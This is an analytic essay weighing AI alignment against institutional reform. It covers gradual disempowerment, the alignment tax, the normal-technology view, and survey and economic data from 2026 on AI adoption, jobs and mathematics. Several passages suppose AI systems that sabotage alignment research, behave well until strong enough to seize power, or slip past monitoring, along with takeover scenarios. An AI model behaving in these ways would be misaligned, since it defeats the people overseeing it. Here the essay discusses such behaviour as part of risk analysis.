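A takeover would make the reforms worthless, as someone who puts alignment first can point out, but this reduces their expected value only in proportion to the chance of a takeover. At a 20% chance the reforms keep four-fifths of their value, and at 90% they keep a tenth. People's guesses about these chances vary widely. When Kulveit and colleagues posted *Gradual Disempowerment* online, one commenter gave about 10% to a direct takeover, after allowing for safeguards, and around 40% to something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration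 of power or the loss of democracy. By contrast, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that the disempowerment of all people despite technical alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a misalignment catastrophe. The two guesses are closer than they look, because the commenter's 40% includes extreme concentration of power.

The two dangers may be linked. About a year after the paper, Kulveit's co-author David Krueger wrote in *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* that one of the most likely outcomes is a mixture of the two, in which competition pushes people both to hand more and more over to AI and to race recklessly towards superintelligence. In this scenario, they ignore the warning signs and at some point a rogue AI appears. If he is right, the slow process helps to cause the fast one, and reducing competitive pressure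 would help with both.

David Duvenaud, another co-author, concedes more. He describes the paper as largely about a sustained period of technological unemployment without breakthroughs in alignment or cooperation, and accepts that arguing for faster change "would be a good objection" to that scenario. A very short timeline with a very fast takeoff therefore weakens the case for this particular structural danger but strengthens the general complaint that institutions are too slow.

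### Would aligned AI be enough?

In the comments under the same post, Ryan Greenblatt doubted that humanity could lose power in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe if developers could align each AI system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. His objection does not depend on timelines. Duvenaud agreed that it was an obvious objection and that the paper had not directly addressed it.

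Greenblatt starts from the fact that people now own the capital and hold the offices. Suppose each of them has an AI system that faithfully represents their interests. This representation would be cheap, so it could be very detailed. Each person's AI could do whatever a rival AI did to gain money or influence. People would then keep roughly their initial share of influence, though those who chose to consume while others saved would lose some of it. AI safety researchers call this the strategy-stealing assumption, because anyone with an aligned AI can copy a successful strategy.

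This doesn't require people to be generous or to cooperate, because shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their own power. Before adopting a new way of running a company or a ministry, they could ask an AI whether they would lose control, and if so, they would choose something else. Greenblatt accepts that everyone's separate pursuit of power could, in principle, leave everyone with almost nothing, but he doesn't see a plausible way for it to happen and doesn't think the paper supplies one.

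*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers where income will go once people stop earning wages. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push these down to the cost of running the systems, because it is easy to build more computers. If the wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than half and give the money to people. The essay also questions whether the few dozen individuals who run the leading states and AI companies could be disempowered. There are few of them to coordinate, they deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers would warn them of what was coming.

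This is a strong reply to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it assumes that the people at the top are free to act on what they learn. Another reply under the post disputes that they are free today, because chief executives and prime ministers spend much of their time serving the organisations they nominally lead, in return for money and status. A government's own AI adviser might also decline to explain how to overturn the arrangements it works under, even if a politician asked the right question.

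The researcher Steven Byrnes raises a different worry, which he calls the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". An AI that gives people what they want won't make them wiser than they wish to be. The Venezuelan president Hugo Chávez could have consulted any of the world's economists, who would have warned him against price controls, but he either didn't ask or didn't listen. Byrnes sees no reason why an AI adviser would have changed that. Early in the Covid pandemic, American officials blocked testing. Byrnes suspects that if they had had AI assistants, the junior officials would have asked about standard procedure and the senior ones about how to avoid embarrassment, and nobody would have asked the question that mattered.

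A reply to Byrnes is that people who ignore good advice lose out to people who take it, so human influence survives but fewer people hold it. If only one person in a hundred listened, total human influence might fall a hundredfold, but only once. Byrnes answers that some problems can be solved only if nearly everyone cooperates. For example, a race would continue if half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty to end it and the other half thought the idea stupid.

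Duvenaud is unsure whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with an AGI diplomat. The diplomats might find a settlement. Or the cleverest might compete to make threats they cannot withdraw, while the weaker ones refuse a complicated deal because they expect to lose from it eventually. Each diplomat could be perfectly loyal to its own state in either case.

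### The two teams

Krueger reduced the dispute to a simple model. Two teams of people and AI, A and B, compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. The people in A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in B ask for the same thing, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. Krueger predicts that A survives because it didn't insist on human control, and that the people in it are no longer in power.

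Greenblatt asked why the contest should be winner-takes-all, and proposed a version set at the start of a takeoff. Company A is content for AI systems descended from its own to hold power. Company B wants its own people to control as many resources as possible. Either company may be ahead by up to three months, with every lead in that range equally likely. Governments and everyone else do nothing.

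If developers have already solved alignment, B is at almost no disadvantage. Its AI can pursue power the same way A's does, while leaving people the final say over resources and using a tiny fraction of those resources to keep them alive. B wins close to half the time, as it would if it had no scruples.

If nobody has solved alignment, B has to stop and work on it. Greenblatt supposes that a month's delay gives B a 50% chance of success. B's lead, which ran from −3 to +3 months, now runs from −4 to +2, so B is still ahead in 2 cases out of 6. Half of those attempts at alignment succeed:

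2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

B's chance of winning has dropped from about one in two to one in six. Greenblatt acknowledges that this is a heavy loss, but he argues that it happened because B could not align its AI in the time available and A never cared about keeping control. If A's people had cared, the companies could in principle have agreed to slow down together. He would call the result a failure of alignment in a race, and he sees little resemblance to the slow loss of influence the paper describes.

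The figures are guesses, and small changes to them matter. If alignment took two months and still worked half the time, B would be ahead in 1 case out of 6 and would win in 1 out of 12. If it took three months, B would never win. An agreement between the companies that gave B back those three months could help B more than a considerable improvement in its alignment methods. Such an agreement is an institutional remedy, so even in Greenblatt's version, putting alignment first doesn't mean funding only technical research.

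### Paying once or paying for ever

Greenblatt traced his disagreement with Krueger to the "alignment tax", the extra time, money or lost performance required to have an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. Greenblatt thinks a one-time tax can achieve a lasting result, but he understands Krueger to think the tax must be ongoing.

The difference becomes large over repeated rounds of competition. Suppose careful groups lose 10% of their power relative to careless ones. If they lose it only once, they stay at 90% of their rivals' power. If they lose 10% in every round, they have about 35% as much power as their rivals after ten rounds and about 0.5% after fifty.

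Krueger expects developers to face the trade-off between safety and competitiveness repeatedly. He imagines an aligned AI offering to build its owners a successor that would make them win but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and he expects people to accept. If they accept seven such offers in a row, and the risks are independent, the chance that the final system is still aligned is about 48%. A group could refuse or insist on stronger evidence first, but Krueger expects good evidence of alignment to remain extremely costly even if alignment itself becomes easy. Groups willing to ship a system because it seems aligned would then keep gaining on those that check.

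Greenblatt hopes that a sufficiently aligned AI would itself work to keep its successors aligned. Shah and colleagues call this bootstrapping. Earlier, aligned systems design later ones and align them better than people would, because an aligned system will be trying its best. Their plan also has a second line of defence, which monitors and restricts a model in case its training has failed, but this doesn't provide the same benefit. A monitored but misaligned model might be unable to cause a disaster and yet do poor research on its successor, and people might struggle to tell. Somebody therefore has to achieve real alignment at least once before people can stop putting effort into aligning each new system.

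*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that gradual disempowerment is most distinct from other AI risks if AI stays somewhat misaligned for years without trying to seize power. That condition might not last, because during those years millions of superintelligent systems, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, would be working on alignment. They would either make progress, so that each generation is better aligned than the last, or sabotage the work, in which case the danger is an ordinary takeover.

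Misalignment might last if people wanted it to. The same essay also makes the best case it can for the opposing view, using a scenario with about twenty frontier AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI products for customers. In this scenario, slightly misaligned systems are more profitable. Their users come to prefer ideas that excuse the misalignment, such as the belief that an AI's own projects deserve resources, and avoid AI systems that tell them otherwise. People who object build fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Researchers could fix the misalignment, but customers don't ask them to.

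No experiment has settled whether the alignment tax applies only once or again with each new generation of AI, and a forecast of AGI doesn't settle it either. The answer depends on how many times people have to hand over to a new system, and a fast takeoff could fit many generations into one year. If Greenblatt is right, a short timeline calls for an intense effort to get one generation right. If Krueger is right, that effort gives careful groups some time, but they still need an agreement that stops their rivals from undercutting them.

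### What Greenblatt concedes

Greenblatt claims only that some people would stay in control. He accepts that everyone might be out of work quickly, leaving aside protected jobs and government schemes. Another commenter illustrated why with two firms that each have $10,000 a month to spend on labor. The first pays one person $5,000 and spends the rest on five AI workers, while the second spends it all on ten AI workers. Investors would back the second firm, which could cut its prices until the first went bankrupt. Greenblatt didn't contest this. The second firm's owners would still be people, and he thinks they could cheaply keep everyone else alive, since feeding all of humanity now costs around 1% of world output. The commenter replied that food is a low standard, and that maintaining people's current living standards would take closer to all of today's output. Even that could become a small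 fraction of total output if the economy grew enormously, but the unemployed would depend on the owners' willingness to pay for it.

He also concedes that power could be distributed extremely unequally among people, that extremely persuasive AI could drive people mad, and that AI trained with poor standards of reasoning could spread those standards through society. He accepts that rapid industrial growth could destroy most of the natural world. He even finds it "pretty plausible" that more than half of all people would die in conflict during the transition, apart from any concern about misalignment.

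These concessions leave his original argument intact, because humanity does not lose control in any of these cases. A commenter under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a summary of the paper, agrees, calling gradual disempowerment a problem but not an existential threat by itself. Alignment may well be enough for someone who cares only whether any human still steers the future. But a finance minister or a trade union has other concerns, such as mass unemployment, a war that kills billions or permanent rule by a handful of owners. Better institutions are meant to prevent these failures, and Greenblatt's argument does not show that any of them would be avoided.

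He also doubts that the remedies in *Gradual Disempowerment* would do much about war or seizures of power by people. This criticism is fair, but it is a reason to choose different institutional work, such as controls on biological weapons or limits on who can command an AI system. It does not show that alignment would take care of these dangers.

### Alignment is short of time too

Even if alignment were the more important problem, a short timeline would make it harder to solve. In a toy model, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares separates research that many people can do at once from research that has to happen in sequence because each step depends on understanding the last. A field can speed up the first kind by hiring, but the second kind takes years, and an earlier AGI would leave fewer years for it.

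As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that alignment needs 300 researcher-years of work that can be divided among people, plus a chain of discoveries that takes six years no matter how many people work on it. If AGI is ten years away, 30 researchers can finish the divisible work in time, and the chain will be complete with four years to spare. If AGI is three years away, the field could hire 100 researchers and finish the divisible work in time, but it would be only halfway through the chain.

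DeepMind's plan shows researchers adapting to this kind of pressure. Because timelines may be very short, Shah and colleagues want safety measures that a developer could put in place at any time, so they focus on those that fit easily into current training methods. Other approaches might give stronger theoretical guarantees, but it is unclear whether they would be ready in time. The plan leaves out several kinds of longer-term research, including the mathematical theory of agents, a science of how deep learning works, and formal methods. Shah and colleagues think these deserve investment. This research is also the kind most likely to need many years of sequential work.

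AI could shorten the chain by doing the thinking faster. Shah and colleagues expect it to help with tasks common to capabilities and safety research, such as running experiments and building datasets, and so to speed up both at roughly similar rates in the near term. They find it hard to predict which will gain more after that. If safety research falls behind, researchers would still have too little time to work on each new generation of models, even with more help from AI than before.

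Alignment and institutional reform can therefore both run out of time. AI can probably speed up alignment more than reform, since a laboratory can give research to AI without asking voters. But alignment has the shorter deadline because of the risk of a takeover, while most failures of reform take longer to become permanent. On a short enough timeline there isn't enough time for either, so a lack of time can't be the reason for ranking one above the other.

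Duvenaud himself thinks work on the danger of an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to seize power is still underfunded. He describes gradual disempowerment as "much less shovel-ready", with fewer projects that a funder could start immediately. He also suspects that the two problems require somewhat different skills, in which case moving a good alignment researcher to institutional reform might help with neither.

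## The case that people and organisations set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. People who would start with institutions and people who would start with alignment both tend to expect society to change soon after AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet as a normal technology, which can still be important. They mean that AI will spread much as those did, and that people can stay in control of it.

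### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages between a laboratory result and a changed society. In a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gave an example of each stage and listed what slows it down.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Innovation, meaning new products | An AI code editor | A capable model may be unreliable, and developers need to learn from users |
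| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People take time to learn, and safety matters |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Firms have to reorganise, and laws and norms have to change |

The last stage is the least predictable because it often requires many people to act together. Factories had to reorganise to make good use of electricity. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

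The early stages also depend on the later ones. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours to surpass every human player. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because each version had to drive on real roads to collect data for the next, and safety limited how quickly companies could expand the trials. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem wherever AI has to discover something new about people, as in drug testing or economic policy. Societies probably won't let developers expand such experiments quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they shouldn't.

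In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. If AI needs decades to learn the same skill, that may only reflect how much data today's systems need, and later systems could need far less. This is a good answer for driving, but it works less well for medicine, where even a perfect learner would have to wait five years to measure five-year survival.

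### The sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known example of the gap between a test and ordinary use is a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors try to catch early. The tool, sold by the medical records software company Epic, seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

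A later study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), suggests one reason. On data collected before patients had any treatment or tests, the tool did no better than a coin toss. The tool may have been picking up doctors' suspicions, since a doctor who orders a test often already suspects something.

In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They think safety is a major reason for this, because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every setting.

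The sepsis case is strong evidence that a good test result is a poor guide to how useful a tool will be, but weak evidence that safety demands hold adoption back. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted the tool since 2017. It didn't need FDA review, and no formal system monitored its safety across hospitals. Hospitals adopted a poor tool faster than anyone found out it was poor, which is itself an institutional failure.

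### A short timeline with a long transition

In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and many of the limits on deployment lie outside the system, where better technical design can't remove them. So neither a new breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change whether someone accepts their view.

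If people and organisations set the pace of change, institutions could still have decades to adapt after a laboratory automates its own research, even if that happens soon.

The argument changes for the most demanding definitions of AGI. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with three of the people who wrote AI 2027. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and cheaper. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if companies develop and deploy it within the next decade, things will not be normal at all.

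Narayanan and Kapoor therefore claim that strong AGI won't arrive soon, because nobody can build it in a laboratory without a long interaction with the real world. They don't claim that society would absorb it slowly if it did arrive soon. They expect a long transition (W) for an automated researcher inside one company and a long preparation time (P) for strong AGI. On their view, institutions get decades in both cases, but for different reasons, so someone could accept the long transition and reject the long preparation time.

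Recursive self-improvement could undermine both. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if AI developers achieve it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote from July 2026, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

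### Reform without a deadline

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the position and announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They set out four theses:

1. Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could benefit society broadly.
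2. The speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in capabilities will.
3. Existing institutions provide stability in a turbulent period, but they need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.
4. Managing AI risks takes many defences, and alignment is only one of them. Resilience is the most neglected and must become central.

They use "resilience" to mean, roughly, the capacity to respond well to harms that nobody predicted. In his World Bank talk, Narayanan included a free press and fair labour markets among the foundations to protect.

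The three now take self-improvement more seriously than the 2025 essay did, and they plan to measure progress towards it. But they see a "growing chasm" between open-ended work and tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, so it is compatible with this result.

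Kapoor and colleagues place their view on a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks to that transformation. Technological determinists, who think superintelligence will overcome the bottlenecks, are at the top left. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives there, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing the growth of capabilities. People at the bottom right treat existing professions, organisations and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves at the top right, where people take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously, and they want more people to join them there.

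The same person sometimes makes arguments from both sides. Kapoor and colleagues link to an essay in which Amodei predicts a century of progress within a few years, as an example of determinism. But in his June 2026 essay, Amodei warns that AI-designed drugs will overload the regulatory process, which is an argument about bottlenecks.

Kapoor and colleagues also use medicine as their main example. A determinist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. Someone at the bottom right answers that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues think this answer identifies the right bottleneck, but that people should also ask whether drug testing could be faster, what prevents more of it from happening in computer simulations, and how regulators could work differently.

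Ruxandra Teslo, who works on clinical trial policy, agrees in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026). She expects regulation and trials to hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI. She compares drugs to housing, where better building technology has existed for decades but prices are higher than ever because political will is lacking.

The case for reform here does not depend on when AGI arrives, because slow trials delay useful drugs either way. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that anyone can plan around a forecast of AI's social effects. They note that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like was eerily accurate about the technology but, as he conceded, mostly wrong about the direction of social change. So even a government that knew when AGI would arrive would have to guess which social effects to prepare for.

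However, the bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues want to remove also give institutions extra time to adapt. If a regulator approves AI-designed drugs in two years instead of eight, patients benefit, but hospitals, insurers and pension funds have less time to adjust. Reforming one institution can shorten the transition for the others. The order of reforms therefore matters even if AI spreads slowly, and the four theses don't establish what that order should be.

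### Can AI speed up a bureaucracy?

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi give another reason to doubt that AI will quickly make government faster in *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They compare AI to markets and bureaucracies, which are also ways of organising relationships among people. They do not think AGI would bring a "truly post-human bureaucracy", and they expect messy results when imperfect technology meets complicated institutions.

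*How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell's own summary on Programmable Mutter, argues that much writing about AGI mistakenly treats a bureaucracy as a device for carrying out orders from the top, with lower officials as the main obstacle. If that were right, replacing officials with AI would remove most of the delay. But officials also learn how a rule works in practice, and their superiors may need to change the rule as a result. Doing this well requires better communication between the top and the bottom, and between officials and the public, which an AI that only carried out orders faster would not provide.

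The main example is DOGE, Elon Musk's attempt to cut large parts of the American civil service. Its staff used language models and AI agents for open-ended tasks, often very badly. Farrell and Shalizi argue that speculation about AGI was one of the many things that inspired the project. The case supports the claim that people set the pace, but it also shows that they can choose a fast one. A belief that AGI was near helped drive rapid institutional change before any AI could do the work well.

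### Going around slow institutions

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor most about recursive self-improvement, which it expects to make the limits they propose irrelevant. It also objects that they study the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software to its records and train its doctors. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion only has to type a question, and some do so against their employer's policy.

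The two sides read the evidence on doctors' use of AI very differently. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The figures may not conflict, because "clinical decision-making" can cover much more than diagnosis. Neither figure measures how often AI changed a patient's treatment.

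Institutions that wait could also lose out to competitors. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a generally sympathetic account of the normal-technology view, describes how start-ups or lightly regulated countries could overtake cautious rivals. Some companies might ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws. A new firm run mostly by AI would have no old departments to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that newcomers also face regulation, legal liability and customers who care about safety.

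How far a newcomer can get depends on the sector. Uber needed only willing drivers and passengers, while a new drug company needs a regulator's approval. Nobody can found a rival parliament or tax office and take over the old one's work. Competition is therefore likely to speed up firms more than public institutions. A labour ministry would then face rapid change in the economy while its own procedures stayed slow, which is what people with short timelines fear. Adoption is already uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years, but that experts expect self-driving vehicles to remain in limited use in 2030.

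Very capable AI might also remove the bottlenecks itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the argument that such systems could adapt to an organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. If so, today's modest productivity gains are a poor guide to what happens after AGI. Some people also expect AI to persuade officials to change the rules. When Teslo described the problem of clinical trials at a dinner, an employee of an AI laboratory replied that AGI would soon be "hyperpersuasive". Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) lists that forecast among those that have already proved wrong or soon will. But a legislature contains opposing interests, and each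 side could have its own persuasive AI.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion, but objects that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and not evidence of how unusual AI is. This objection bears on whether AI should be called "normal". It does not weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about time, because that argument is about how institutions behave.

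A more damaging objection is that some harms need only a few users. The AI Futures Project's scenario, AI 2027, depends mainly on AI laboratories, the government and the military adopting AI. The laboratories already use their newest models in their own research, with little regulation to stop them. In 2025 the American Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, earlier than AI 2027 had predicted. Slow adoption by most hospitals and insurers would not prevent a small group from using AI to seize power.

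Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that the harm comes from deployment, but for these dangers, deployment could happen inside a single company or army. The transition could then be very short, even if AI takes decades to spread through the economy. Mass unemployment and the loss of taxes on wages require thousands of employers to adopt AI, so the normal-technology view offers much more reassurance about them than about dangers that one organisation could cause.

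### What the two camps agree on

The joint statement of November 2025 came out of a workshop that July, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 authors agreed "only barely". Their median forecasts were 2030, 2033 and 2035, and they have since moved them earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

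Their agreement on policy doesn't depend on those dates. Both sides want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems, and governments to build the expertise to follow the industry. Both oppose giving current AI autonomous control over nuclear weapons, government decisions or other critical systems. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. They also agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, so Narayanan and Kapoor accept that work inside a laboratory can matter before the technology spreads.

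Narayanan and Kapoor agree with AI 2027 that alignment is unsolved and that nobody should rely on it as the only defence. AI 2027 treats a solution as extremely important for strong AGI, because it predicts that other ways of controlling AI will fail as the AI becomes superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those other controls to provide much of the protection.

Most of the shared proposals concern AI companies and the government's ability to oversee them. The statement includes no plan for replacing taxes on wages, retraining workers or reforming the courts. Both camps support building the capacity to oversee AI now, however far away AGI is, but they have not agreed on how much of the rest of society needs to change before AGI arrives.

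## Does faster AI progress bring faster social change?

If people and organisations set the pace of change, a year of rapid AI progress should leave most of the economy much as it was. That is roughly what happened in 2026, but AI also radically changed mathematics within months that year. Any estimate of transition time (W) has to account for both.

### What employers report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI. More than 90% of executives reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee. The average reported productivity gain over the three years was 0.29%.

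That average is approximate, because executives chose from five bands and the economists gave each band a typical value. It also covers three years in which many firms had barely started using AI. Among the British firms, the share using AI rose from 61% to 71% in less than a year, and executives' own use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. A firm that bought its first AI tools in autumn 2025 had little to report by January. The survey also leaves out firms that didn't exist yet, including new firms built around AI, where people expecting a fast transition would look first.

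The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is almost five times the gain they had seen so far but still less than half a percent a year. They also expected AI to cut employment by 0.7%. By summer 2026, executives expected almost no net effect on jobs, although more than 40% of firms expected AI to either raise or lower their employment.

The US Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares the answers. In the winter of 2023–24, 94.6% of businesses reported no change. Two years later 95.7% did, although the share of businesses using AI had at least doubled. If AI cut jobs wherever it spread, the percentage reporting no change should have fallen.

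Businesses buy AI faster than they reorganise around it. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Estimates of adoption vary so much because the survey questions differ. Yotzov and colleagues, for example, count robots and older kinds of machine learning.

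However, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, reports productivity gains from AI, with the largest in finance and high-skill services.

The most informative evidence on speed comes from Denmark, where the central bank can match firms' answers about AI to monthly records of every wage payment. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) compared firms that first used AI in 2023 with non-adopters, measuring each firm's employment against its own earlier trend. Employment at adopters had fallen 6% further below trend than at non-adopters after two years, and 11% further by late 2025. The gap came from reduced hiring, with no sign of extra layoffs. It arose entirely in firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which employ too few people to affect the national total.

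An 11% gap is large, but a survey of executives could easily miss it, since a manager who fills fewer vacancies may not think that AI has cut jobs. AI may not have caused the whole gap, because firms choose when to adopt it and early adopters may have been about to slow their hiring anyway. If the Danish timing is typical, most of the effect at firms that adopted AI in 2025 won't appear until 2027 or later.

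### What the national figures can show

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate the data-centre boom's effect on the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Most of the equipment was imported, and imports don't add to GDP, so the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market gains, the increase was about 0.6%.

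This estimate measures spending. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later uses it to run a hospital differently. Furman leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, and he calls the signs of them "debatable and not large". The surge in spending began only in mid-2024, which does show that companies can change the physical world quickly when they have the money and the permits.

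Productivity should be a better guide to how fast firms are changing. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had grown 2.1% over the previous year, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. So AI progress sped up while productivity growth, if anything, slowed.

Economists disagree about whether AI explains the recent pickup in productivity growth. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as the economy moved into a "harvest phase". Carollo and colleagues think the pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

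The harvest idea comes from the "J-curve", in which a new technology lowers productivity before raising it. In Feng's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026) ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Furman sorts firms into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet benefited, which lowers their productivity. Most have not really started. Perhaps 10% have worked it out and are gaining a lot. If he is right, weak productivity figures today don't rule out a surge later, because they could mean either that AI doesn't help or that firms are still learning to use it.

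Furman forecasts that productivity growth will rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year. Output per hour doubles in about 47 years at 1.5% growth and in 28 years at 2.5%. The faster rate would be a major improvement by the standards of recent decades, but it is far from a century of change in ten years.

Figures on layoffs are harder to interpret. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. The count may be too high because it relies on companies' own explanations. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that firms were using AI as an excuse for having hired too many people during the pandemic. The count also misses jobs that firms never advertised, which is how the Danish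 adopters shrank.

*November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000. The low rate rules out mass unemployment so far, but it is a net figure, and the AI boom is both adding and removing jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than its trend would imply, more than all the layoffs Goldman counted. If that construction stopped, the unemployment rate could rise even if AI's capabilities stayed the same.

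A poll of employed American adults has a similar gap, because it excluded anyone who had lost a job and not found another. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports that about 3% of those polled had lost a job to AI between 2023 and 2026, while 6% had moved into a role that AI created.

Labour's share of income is the closest figure to what people worried about gradual disempowerment would track. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of American domestic income in the third quarter, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). The year is on track to be the first in which the share is below half since records began in 1929. This measure leaves out the self-employed, so it is lower than the 60% often quoted for labour as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues would predict a fall, and this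 one has happened without a rise in unemployment. But profits can outgrow wages for many reasons, and the figure doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

### A field that changed within months

Mathematicians had a very different year. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) lists the main events. In May, an AI model disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In August, OpenAI announced ten AI-generated advances in mathematics and computer science. An AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow, followed in September. On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 other open problems.

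The three surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. Of these, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over "the last couple of months". Almost all respondents answered before the October release. The three warn that the survey was informal and spread through email lists and word of mouth, and that worried people may have been more likely to respond. It also measures intentions, and some who expect to leave will stay.

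Expert opinion changed as quickly. A postdoctoral researcher in Madrid gave a talk on AI in mathematics in June 2026 and soon had to revise it substantially. The written version, *AI in mathematics 2026 from assistant to top researcher*, reports that only seven weeks earlier, mathematicians were saying that AI could carry out research but not choose its direction.

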